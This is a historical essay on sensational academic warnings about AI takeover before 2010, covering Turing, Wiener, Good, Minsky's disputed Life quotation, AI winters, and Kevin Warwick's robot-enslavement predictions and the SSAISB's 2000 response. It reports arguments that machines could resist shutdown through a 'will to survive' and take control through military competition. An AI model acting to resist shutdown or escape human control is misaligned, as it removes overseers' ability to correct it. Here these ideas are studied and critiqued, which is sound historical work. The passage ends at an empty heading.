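# Sensational academic warnings about AI before 2010 and their effect on the subject's credibility

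## Why AI researchers were already wary of bold predictions

Between the mid-1990s and 2010, a small number of academics and futurists told the public that intelligent machines would enslave or replace humanity, or that people would fight a war over whether to build them. The best known were Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England; Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who worked on artificial brains; and the forecasters of a technological "singularity". In the same years, academics who tried to discuss the dangers of advanced AI more soberly often found that colleagues would not take the subject seriously. Many people blame this on a few professors whose false alarms in the newspapers discredited those who raised the subject after them.

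That account may be right, but AI researchers had reasons to distrust large claims about thinking machines long before Warwick gave his first interview. The field's founders had made such claims in the 1950s and 1960s, and the claims had failed. The forty or so years before the dramatic warnings began help show whether the warnings made the subject disreputable or whether it already was.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses a looser definition, AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, and notes that the definition is still debated. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The word comes from mathematics and physics, and enthusiasts credit the mathematician John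 von Neumann with first applying it to technological progress. Fisher and Severini report that it has since acquired at least nine overlapping meanings. AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Stigma here means the ridicule, lost standing and refusal of colleagues to engage that professionals face when they take a subject seriously in public.

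A careful advocate argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic and states the premises, uncertainty and research questions involved. A sensational warning, by contrast, is a dramatic public prediction of machine takeover or mass death, stated with more confidence or detail than its evidence supports. It is unfair to call a warning sensational without examining its argument, because a frightening conclusion does not show that the argument is bad.

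### Turing, Wiener and Good

Warnings that machines could take control are about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, who had worked out the mathematical basis of computing in the 1930s, gave one in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He presented it to a panel of academics on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that if thinking machines are possible, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they got started, and that people should therefore "expect the machines to take control" at some stage. (Slate Star Codex's 2015 blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the passage but gives it the title of a different talk.) In another broadcast that year, quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if that worked, he thought, humanity would feel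 greatly humbled. He didn't say in either passage when machines might take control.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, set out the worry more systematically. It began by rejecting the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Such a machine also works much faster than its operators, so by the time they understand what it is doing, it may be too late to stop it.

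Wiener argued that the choice of a machine's goal is critical. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a learning machine trains on war games and then controls nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people need to make certain that the purpose they give a machine is the one they "really desire".

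Wiener was careful about predicting dates. Some of his friends expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction himself, saying he was no chess expert.

The third early statement came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war. Good developed the argument in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, as flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper, records, and published it in 1965. It runs in three steps:

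1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people ever need to make.

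The last step of Good's argument has a condition that later writers often drop, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good apparently did not expect people to work out how to control it themselves.

The argument's weak point is its third step, which Good called unquestionable. It assumes that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, and Good gives no support for this in the paragraph that made the argument famous. But he does state his premises, so a reader can see where to attack the argument. Good did not write it as a warning. The paper opens "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", because he thought humanity needed better thinking to get through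 the Cold War. In 1998 he wrote, in biographical notes for an award ceremony, that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". Nobody read the notes out at the ceremony, and Barrat found them among Good's papers after his death.

Good also predicted dates badly. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the year 2000, and in 1970 he proposed about 1994, give or take ten years. By 1995, both 1978 and 1994 had passed, which gave anyone who wanted to ignore his argument about control a reason to do so.

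Very little research followed from any of this. Good complained in the paper itself that people raised the point "so seldom outside of science fiction". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, did raise it in 1963 as a question that people often discussed. He answered that, judging by the intelligence of existing machines, the problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. This was reasonable given the programs of 1963, which could barely translate a sentence, but it gave nobody a reason to start work. Decades later, a member of the internet forum LessWrong posted extracts under the title *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* and remarked on how strongly they overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. That surprise suggests the forum's work had not developed continuously from Wiener's.

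### Promises that failed

While almost nobody studied the danger, several of the field's leaders were publicly predicting success. Critics most often quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, who predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers commonly date the prediction to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960.

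He also argues that its reputation is worse than it deserves. In the surrounding passage Simon predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear that he had anything like AGI in mind. This defence is rather generous, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Even if machines outdid people at everything, people would keep a comparative advantage in whatever work the machines' lead was smallest. Other remarks Simon made in 1960 are harder to defend. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a historical column in *Communications of the ACM*, the computing profession's main magazine, quotes him expecting machines to be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. In 1957 he had said that a computer would be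 world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published the most sensational prediction of the period, though the researcher it was attributed to may never have said it. In an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, who ran AI research at MIT, as saying "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months later it would reach genius level, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable".

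Minsky denied having said what *Life* quoted, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and called the quotation "made up" in a 1997 book. Muehlhauser gives good grounds for believing him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as ready to roam the moon for months when it could hardly get down a straight corridor. Researchers who had hosted him said he described demonstrations they had never given. But the only evidence that Minsky was a cautious realist in 1970 is his own recollection. In 1967 he had written in his own book that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That prediction was vaguer and much less silly than the *Life* quotation, but it was still badly wrong.

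The episode shows why it matters where a professor makes a claim. Other specialists normally review a scholarly paper before it appears, and its readers expect premises they can check. In a trade book, which a commercial publisher sells to general readers, the author still chooses the words, but nobody has to referee them and the publisher wants a title that sells. In a newspaper or magazine interview, the reporter picks the quotations, an editor writes the headline, and the professor may not see the result until it is published. A press quotation is therefore decent evidence of what colleagues and the public read, but poor evidence of what the speaker would have defended in a seminar. Both matter for the study of stigma, because colleagues form opinions from what they read. Minsky's denial is less well known than the quotation, which remains a stock example of early AI hype.

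### The winters

By the mid-1970s, AI researchers themselves could see that the field had achieved less than it had promised. Drew McDermott, then a young AI scientist, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He wrote this twenty years before the robot-takeover headlines, when the claims that had hurt AI's reputation were promises about what it would achieve.

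Histories usually count two "AI winters", periods in which AI's funding and reputation collapsed after promises went unmet. They date the first from about 1974 and blame it largely on a 1973 report that the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and work on understanding the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious project that claimed to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

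The extent of the damage is disputed. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify cuts at one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. American military funding did tighten at about the same time, but Congress had its own reasons, chiefly worry about the Pentagon's influence over universities during the Vietnam War. The field also kept growing during the years when it is supposed to have fared worst. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, although membership is a better measure of interest than of reputation. The column adds that any slowdown fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose people went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs. Those speeches and memoirs could have spread a lesson about overpromising through the whole field,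 even if most of it had lost nothing.

There is some evidence that this wariness spread. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and another 32 per cent within fifty. After that, experts mostly stopped publishing such forecasts. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The search certainly missed some. Muehlhauser came across several himself, and he warns that the people who ran the search belonged to one particular circle. Still, three in two decades is very few for a field whose founders had made such predictions freely.

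The promises of the next boom, in the early 1980s, were narrower. Companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with human specialists to a task such as diagnosing blood infections or configuring computer orders. The older researchers were nervous. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982, "We're being whipsawed by our history". At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, McDermott opened a panel by describing a worst case in which the big government projects and the start-ups fail, research money disappears, and "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He said some people were calling this scenario the "AI Winter".

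He had described it as unlikely, but by the end of the decade most of it had happened. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, from the same series of columns in Communications of the ACM, describes this as the only real AI winter and says it lasted two decades. Firms that had bought software to replace experts found that they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, the most famous user, had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. The American military gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. In a large sample of English-language books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in 2010 as at its peak. Between 1995 and 2010, no one won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI.

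McDermott's line about changing names also came true, though embarrassment was only part of the reason. The neural network research that led to today's systems continued under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Its researchers avoided the name "AI" partly because the field's leaders had defined AI around hand-written symbolic rules and excluded neural networks. Universities still taught AI, and the model computer science curriculum of 1991 gave every student nine hours of lectures on AI and robotics, as many as on databases. But researchers in the 1990s had learned to avoid general claims about what machines would soon be able to do. Many did well by working on narrower problems, such as recognising handwriting or planning a robot's path, without mentioning human-level intelligence in their grant applications. This habit was well established by the time Warwick began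 talking to reporters about robots taking over, though whether it explains the later stigma better than the warnings do is a separate question.

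## The robot-takeover claims of Kevin Warwick

Kevin Warwick trained as a control engineer. He left school at sixteen, spent six years as a telephone apprentice and technician, and then took a degree in electrical engineering at Aston University. According to doc.surf's *Kevin Warwick*, his 1982 doctoral thesis was "Self-tuning controllers via the state space". It was on control theory, the mathematics of making a system such as a heating plant or a robot arm behave as intended. Most of his published work was in this field, which is respectable but gives no special insight into when machines will outthink people.

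In 1988 Warwick became professor and head of the Department of Cybernetics at Reading. He told Abram (2019), in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, an interview for the charity Archives of IT, that the department was in trouble. It had about seven academics and too few students, and he had to make the course more interesting and bring in research money. Newspaper coverage helps with both, but that is no reason to think him insincere, since he was still giving much the same warning in 2019, long after he needed to save the department.

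### The seven robots

Warwick gave the most alarming version of his claim at the annual conference of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, where scientists present their work to the public and the press. He told the meeting that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years, and could decide to destroy the human race soon afterwards. Tech Monitor, summarising a *Daily Telegraph* report, described seven little robots that looked like "desktop tricycles for mice", charged about at random, ran away from anyone who approached, and could travel in a line like ducks.

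The year of this talk is uncertain because the Tech Monitor item is undated. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported a talk Warwick gave to the Association in September 1995, but that report mentions no robots and gives far longer timescales. It says that a computer matching some human thinking abilities would arrive within 50 years, and that a takeover could begin by the end of the 21st century. Reporters can describe the same talk differently, but the difference between 15 years and 50 suggests two separate talks. Arthur (1996), in *Coming soon*, reported a similar warning from another engineer, Roland Burns of the University of Plymouth, who told the Association's 1996 meeting that an intelligent refrigerator might lock the doors and get rid of its owner so that the household ran more efficiently.

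The Reading group's robots, called the Seven Dwarfs, were real research. They used ultrasonic sensors to avoid obstacles, looked for a charging station when their batteries ran low, and improved by trial and error. In 1998 one of them learned to move around a pen in Reading and then trained another robot in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) quotes Warwick calling this a fairly simple demonstration that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do".

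That is true, and Wiener had made the same point about checkers programs in 1960. But it doesn't bear on whether machines would match people in 15 years. The robots appealed to audiences partly because people read feelings and intentions into them. A machine with a distance sensor and a rule for backing away from things looks frightened. The publicity encouraged this. As late as 2004, the University of Illinois Press advertised the American edition of *March of the Machines* by crediting Warwick with robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings". Bishop, a former Reading colleague who rejected the takeover prediction from the start, recalls in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* the group's claim that its robots were "as conscious as a slug".

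### From intelligence to slavery

Century, a London trade publisher, brought out Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) on 6 March 1997 with the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. The next day the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a weekly paper for university staff, carried his essay *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). The argument goes like this:

1. Humans dominate the earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, many of which are stronger or faster.
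2. Machine intelligence has no ceiling at the human level. Machines need not think as people do, or be conscious, to become far more intelligent, and unlike brains they can join into networks that keep growing.
3. Military competition hands these machines control. A system that launches missiles automatically when attacked might choose to fire first, especially if the enemy has a similar system, and the side with the more intelligent system wins.
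4. Switching the machines off becomes impossible. In a war it would leave a country defenceless, and in peacetime people depend too heavily on networks such as the internet.
5. Once machines reach roughly human intelligence, people must be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

In the book, Warwick added economic pressure to his argument, since firms automate to save money. He wrote that machines able to modify themselves might come to resist their owners, because those that happened to change towards a "will to survive" would be more likely to stay running. He also called for an international treaty to stop intelligent machines from proliferating.

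Warwick devoted a chapter of his book to the year 2050. Fehlinger (1999) quoted long passages from the revised edition in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, a post to an internet mailing list. In these passages, machines keep human labourers in camps, castrate them, and trim their brains to remove anger and abstract thought. The labourers start work at age 12, are worn out by 27 or 28, and are then incinerated. Machines gas the few wild humans who remain. Fehlinger was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk, who had just written that he would not fear the outcome if all humanity shared Warwick's enthusiasm.

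### Which steps hold up

Careful advocates later used the third and fourth steps too. If speed decides a battle, a country that requires human approval for every shot may lose to one that doesn't, so both countries have a reason to give up control even if neither wants to. People can also keep the power to switch a system off yet never use it because they would lose too much by doing so. Both arguments hold even if the machine has no bad intentions. Warwick's account of why machines would try to survive is also better than its reputation, because it doesn't require anyone to build in a desire to live. Later advocates gave the simpler reason that a machine can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, if somebody turns it off.

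The first problem with Warwick's argument is his use of the word "intelligence". Don Braben, reviewing the book in *New Scientist* in May 1997, complained that Warwick never defined it, and described him as one of those specialists who love to share dire predictions drawn from a limited perspective. Andrew (1999), reviewing the revised edition for the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes* under the title *In the Mind of the Machine*, pointed out that for most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. On that definition, it is trivially true that more intelligent machines would dominate people, but Warwick still has to show that machines will gain that power. His evidence in the Salon interview was that they already beat people at arithmetic, speed, memory and logic, but computers had been ahead at arithmetic for fifty years without dominating anyone.

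Warwick argues by analogy that superior machines would enslave humans. He told the 1995 meeting that "we can't rely on intelligent robots being nice and generous" when humans are not nice to less intelligent animals. The analogy is a fair reason not to count on the machines' kindness, but a poor reason to expect them to farm humans. People farm animals for meat, milk and labour, and Warwick's essay gives no reason why a superior machine would want any of these from humans. In the 2050 chapter, human labourers are useful on rough ground and in awkward spaces, but it is odd that machines that have conquered the world would need help there.

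Warwick also sometimes attributed motives to machines that had none. In 1996 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, won its first game against the world champion Garry Kasparov but lost the match. Warwick wrote that the computer had let Kasparov win the series after showing him who was really the better player. Deep Blue chose moves by searching through chess positions and had no notion of its reputation. John Durant picked out the passage in the *New Statesman* and said it wasn't clear how seriously Warwick meant such things. That doubt is damaging because it gives readers reason to distrust his serious claims too.

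Durant's own counter-argument was weaker. He said that computers are "expressions of our power" and that people use them rather than the reverse, which was true in 1997 but doesn't answer a prediction about later machines. He did better to ask why Warwick kept building intelligent robots if he believed his own thesis. Warwick replied to Christopher, in the interview *Kevin Warwick*, that the danger lay in commercial and military work, while academics mostly publish openly.

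V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, in *Human Physiology* (2000), called the predicted rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They argued that machines are in effect artificial human organs, that people would program them with human goals, and that people could use loyal machines against any that went wrong. The second argument assumes that people can give machines the goals they intend, but one of Warwick's own robots had shown how this can fail. Rogerr, a waist-high metal dome on wheels, was supposed to follow Warwick round a half-marathon by keeping a constant distance from an infrared transmitter at his waist. The sun also gives off infrared, and Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, reported that Rogerr set off in the wrong direction and fell over a kerb. Warwick told Abram that the robot had tried to do what its builders asked, which was not what they wanted. Wiener's bottle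 factory fails in the same way, and the half-marathon is a much better argument for caution than the camps of 2050.

Andrew also raised the point about loyal machines, which is probably the best objection in any of the reviews. Warwick compares a growing machine network with a single brain that can't grow. But a breakaway group of machines would face humans working with all the other machines, which makes a takeover look rather less likely. The objection holds only if the other machines stay loyal and the breakaway group doesn't get too far ahead of them.

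Yet Andrew did not dismiss the book. He thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting a deliberate, orchestrated takeover, and suggested likelier disasters: machines enlisted in human wars, harmful side effects that people play down for short-term gain, and reliance on systems that then fail unexpectedly. He said the message deserved careful attention and guessed that most people in AI and computing would, like him, broadly sympathize with Warwick's approach. He was writing in a cybernetics journal, a sympathetic venue for Warwick, so his guess may be wrong, but it is some evidence against the idea that every specialist found the subject absurd from the start.

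### The dated predictions

According to the cover of the 1997 hardback, robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years, and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years. The publisher made a bolder claim in its description of the book, that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. Warwick gave further forecasts in interviews, and OpenMind asked him about one from 2013 in its 2019 interview *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*.

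| Made | Prediction | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, reported by Connor | A computer matching some human thinking abilities within 50 years | 2045 | Met early, though the bar was low |
| 1990s, reported by Tech Monitor | Robots as intelligent as humans within 15 years | About 2010 | Wrong |
| 1997, book cover | Robots with the brain power of cats within 5 years | 2002 | Wrong |
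| 1997, publisher's description | Robots possibly as intelligent as humans in 10 years | 2007 | Wrong |
| 1997, book cover | Robots more intelligent than humans in 10 to 50 years | 2007–2047 | Early end wrong, late end open |
| 1999, Salon | Computer brains with roughly human power in 20 to 30 years | 2019–2029 | Warwick told Abram in 2019 that AI was not there yet; still open |
| 2013, OpenMind | Perhaps a robot with a brain the size of a human's in 10 to 15 years | 2023–2028 | Not built by 2019, Warwick said; "size" is ambiguous |

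The forecasts that failed outright are the short-term ones, each of which reached the public through a publisher or a newspaper. The longer-term ones have held up much better. AI systems in 2026 outdo most people at a great deal of intellectual work, and a forecast range that runs to 2047 no longer looks foolish. But anyone judging Warwick in 2002 or 2007 could check only the near dates, and no robot of 2002 could hunt, climb or find its way round a strange house as a cat does. The estimates for human-level machines also varied from ten years to fifty within a short period, with no visible calculation behind any of them, so colleagues had little reason to treat them as more than guesses.

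### The implants

Warwick argued that if machines were going to outstrip the human brain, people should connect their brains to machines, and he told Salon that this was "a race against time". By 2000, when he published a second popular book, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence*, he was presenting such connections as humanity's only hope. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a fairly warm review, found much of *QI* sensible but said that his habit of pushing arguments to "sensational extremes" had not helped his standing with more cautious colleagues.

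Warwick's first implant did very little to join brain and machine, because it had no connection to his nerves. In August 1998 his family doctor put a glass capsule 23 millimetres long into his left arm. It held an identification chip of a kind that manufacturers used to label computers. For nine days sensors in his department's doorways detected the chip, and the building opened doors, switched on lights and greeted him by name. A card in his pocket could have done the same, and Radford (1998), in *Cyborg scientist opens a door to the future*, pointed out that smart cards, smart buildings and silicon implants all existed already. Warwick nevertheless told Salon that linking up in this way changes who a person is, and that "You do become a 'borg". The story was covered around the world, though by his account his sixteen-year-old daughter handled the publicity, photocopying notes and sending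 them to newspapers.

The second implant was a serious experiment. On 14 March 2002 surgeons placed an array of 100 tiny electrodes in the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, just below the wrist. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) described 22 wires running from the array under the skin. Warwick told Abram that researchers had previously used the device only in chickens' nerves, and that he had signed a note promising not to use it in people.

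Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003) published the results in the *Archives of Neurology*, a refereed medical journal, as *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*. Sensors on an artificial hand measured force and slipping, and the implant passed these readings to Warwick's nerve as electrical stimulation. Blindfolded, he learned to make the hand grip an unseen object with suitable force. He also did this from New York with the hand in Reading, and steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand. The team found no infection or lasting damage, and removed the implant after three months because the connection through the skin was wearing out. His responses improved during the trial, which suggested that he was learning to interpret the signals. A trial on one healthy volunteer, who was also the lead author, can't show how well the method would work for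 patients, but Warwick had done what he reported. Gasson, Hutt and colleagues (2005) described the same implant for control engineers in *Invasive neural prosthesis for neural signal detection and nerve stimulation*.

Warwick promised the newspapers more than his experiments delivered. In 1998 he described a planned link between his nervous system and that of his wife, Irena, as "telepathy, but for real", and by 2000 he hoped to feel her emotions. On 10 June 2002 his doctor put two electrodes into a nerve in Irena's arm, and when she closed her hand Warwick felt a pulse. Sending a crude signal between two nervous systems was interesting, but it was not telepathy. The committee of Britain's oldest AI society had already protested in print about his effect on their field. It did so in December 2000, when his only implant had been a chip that opened doors.

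## How British AI researchers answered Warwick in 2000

British AI researchers protested when the Royal Institution, a London charity that promotes science, chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for 2000. Michael Faraday, the pioneer of electromagnetism, began the lectures in 1825 to explain science to young people, and they are now televised over the holiday. According to a profile in Times Higher Education, some scientists responded to the choice by calling Warwick a "buffoon", and others were shocked that he should follow Faraday.

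The series opened on 14 December, with the Seven Dwarfs and a robot cat called Hissing Sid on stage, and Channel 4 planned to show the first lecture on Boxing Day. The production company, Windfall Films, promoted the three programmes in *RI Christmas Lectures 2000* by asking whether increasingly sophisticated robots were leaving humans behind. In *The race to control the robot*, an article for schoolteachers, Warwick was cheerful about the prospect, in contrast to his forecast of labour camps in 2050. He wrote that children who worked with computers and robots throughout their schooling would "steer our existence in new directions", and that people would find out whether the future was Robocop or the Terminator.

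### Complaints about his evidence

Academics had been complaining about Warwick all year. In February 2000 Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex compared him to the people who strapped feathered wings to their arms and jumped off towers, long before anyone made serious progress in flight. The Register's *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001) quotes Whitby's advice to pay more attention to "the serious scientists than to the 'tower jumpers'". The comparison fits Warwick's implant, a chip that did the work of a smart card, better than it fits his takeover prediction, because the tower jumpers were right that people would fly, though wrong about how and when.

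The Register, a British technology news site, had nicknamed Warwick "Captain Cyborg" and was his most persistent critic in the press. Even so, its article *World's first cyborg* (2000) called his academic pedigree impeccable, and complained only that it had found no academic papers behind his more futuristic experiments. The site later questioned Warwick's claim to more than 300 papers, because a search under his name had found fewer than 50. It did not name the index it had used. Indexes of the time missed many conference papers, which make up much of what engineers publish, so the lower figure is probably too low. The dispute matters less than it seemed to at the time, because most of the papers concerned control engineering.

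The critics had a stronger case against his television study. In August 2000 Warwick told the newspapers that watching television could raise a person's IQ, while listening to classical music, drinking orange juice or talking to friends lowered it. The Register called the study a farce whose method failed the most basic scrutiny, and pointed out that it publicised his new book, *QI*. Four months later the Times Higher Education profile still reported, without comment, that Warwick's experiments had shown *This Morning*, a daytime television show, to be better for IQ than last-minute revision.

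A website called Kevin Warwick Watch soon appeared to mock Warwick. Techdirt's *Wired Discovers the Kevin Warwick Watch* (2000), a blog item from September, names David Green as its maker. The blogger found that a recent article in the American magazine *Wired*, supposedly about criticism of Warwick, was mostly about Green's site. The London Review of Books column *Short Cuts* reported that the site also kept count of mentions of Mrs Warwick, and called it hilarious "if slightly unkind". Green (2002), in *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg*, a piece for the BBC website, credited Warwick with an almost intuitive grasp of what makes a good headline, but thought that his media profile had a more serious downside than making other academics envious. Such jokes did not refute Warwick's claims, but they showed other academics that they might be mocked for talking to reporters about robot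 takeover.

One critic, Warwick's Reading colleague Bishop, argued about machines rather than about Warwick. He was due to give a lecture called "Dancing with Pixies" in the town on 24 October 2000, which The Register's *Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts* (2000) advertised as a blow against Warwick. Bishop held that computers can never be conscious. If running the right program were enough to produce a mind, he argued, then nearly every physical object would have one, because one can interpret the changing states of almost anything as the steps of a program. This is a serious argument against the group's claim that its robots were as conscious as a slug, but it does not weaken the takeover prediction, since Warwick had said that machines need not be conscious to dominate people.

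The Register also recalled reporting in 2000 that people were trying to have Warwick removed from the British Association's list of spokespeople because many of his peers felt he was damaging the serious study of AI. It did not name them. In December a group of AI researchers made much the same charge under its own name.

### The committee's article

Colton (2000) wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* on behalf of the committee of the SSAISB, Britain's oldest and largest AI society, whose initials stand for Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. The *Times Higher Education Supplement* published it on 21 December, a week after the first lecture.

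Simon Colton complained that AI could not win, because Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician, told the public that computers would never be intelligent, while Warwick told them that robots would soon be intelligent enough to take over the world. Colton called both men "computologers", who exploit computer science to predict the future much as astrologers draw on astronomy. He wrote that AI researchers had been wrong to leave such opinions largely unchallenged, and that the committee could no longer keep quiet when an event as prominent as the Christmas Lectures was lending them credence.

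The committee was as annoyed with Penrose, who said its field would fail, as it was with Warwick's alarm. But it put two very different kinds of claim under one label. Penrose had an argument, based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and therefore do something that no computer can. Most logicians think this fails, chiefly because mathematicians cannot be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. Still, readers can find the faulty step in his argument, which they cannot do with a horoscope. The insult better suited Warwick's ten-year and fifty-year dates, which came with no calculation.

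The other complaints against Warwick were that he had often repeated the claim that robots would enslave people, that a badge on his shirt would have done as much as his implant, and that calling the exercise an experiment trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. His critics also objected that journalists presented him as an AI expert, though he was "not a spokesman for our subject", and that the influence he gained from the lectures endangered the public perception of science. Colton gave no reason to think that machines would stay less capable than people, or that people could control them if they didn't.

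He wrote that Warwick's opinions were "in many respects far removed from the majority view in AI" and that, in the committee's opinion, most AI researchers did not share the computologers' predictions. A year earlier, Andrew had guessed in his review of Warwick's book that most people in AI and computing would broadly sympathize with its approach. Both may have been right, since a researcher could worry about wars and failing systems, as Andrew did, and still think a robot takeover within a few decades absurd. The committee was better placed than a reviewer in a cybernetics journal to know what British AI researchers thought, but it cited no survey and was also guessing.

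*Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000), a Times Higher Education news story published the same day, made the committee's claim sound stronger. It quoted the words "so far removed from the majority view" but left out "in many respects".

### A policy of not predicting

Colton described how AI researchers were responding to the computologers. To counter Penrose, they were reclaiming words such as "creativity" and "emotion", and the society was organising a conference on them. To discourage people such as Warwick, he wrote, "we refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI". Instead, they worked on automating tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, harmonising melodies, finding protein structures and beating chess grandmasters.

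The policy is understandable given the field's history. Simon's twenty-year forecast and Minsky's forecast of a single generation had embarrassed AI researchers, and any date the committee offered in 2000 would also have been a guess. But it is hard to see how keeping quiet would discourage Warwick. If AI researchers decline to discuss whether robots will take over, reporters will ask someone who is willing to.

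In January 2001 the BBC's news website covered an armed guard robot from Thailand, a gun and a small video camera on a movable platform. It could fire on orders sent over the internet, or at will. The BBC said the idea had horrified British robotics experts, and quoted Warwick as its expert. He said people should think about laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but that robots would find ways round them. *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* (2001), in The Register, was furious because the BBC team had promised to stop using him. Yet it was reasonable to ask an expert about a gun that can fire without a human decision, and the question didn't call for a forecast. Plenty of people in AI could have said something more useful about it than Warwick did.

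The policy also made it easy to confuse forecasting when machines will surpass people with working out what would follow if they did. An author can do the second while refusing to do the first. Wiener had done so in 1960, when he declined to say when a machine would play master-level chess but wrote at length about what goes wrong when a machine has the wrong purpose. Colton did call for "a reasoned debate" about the technological future, but he mentioned nobody in the society who was holding one about the dangers of very capable machines. The main American society for AI researchers did not convene a panel on the subject until 2008.

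The committee also did not keep strictly to its own rule. Times Higher Education reported that committee members were considering a conference under the banner "robots won't rule", which is a prediction about the long-term future of AI.

Colton presented the silence as a response to people like Warwick, but researchers had mostly stopped publishing forecasts of human-level AI by the mid-1970s, when Warwick was a telephone technician. Warwick gave them another reason not to publish them. The harm that Colton alleged was also narrower than the harm that people now attribute to the early warnings. He said that Warwick distorted the public image of AI, but not that Warwick had made it harder for anyone else to study the risks, and he did not mention anyone who was trying to. The article is good evidence that AI researchers found talk of a robot takeover embarrassing and wanted the public to know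 that it did not come from them. It is much weaker evidence that they would have welcomed the subject from somebody more careful.

### The replies

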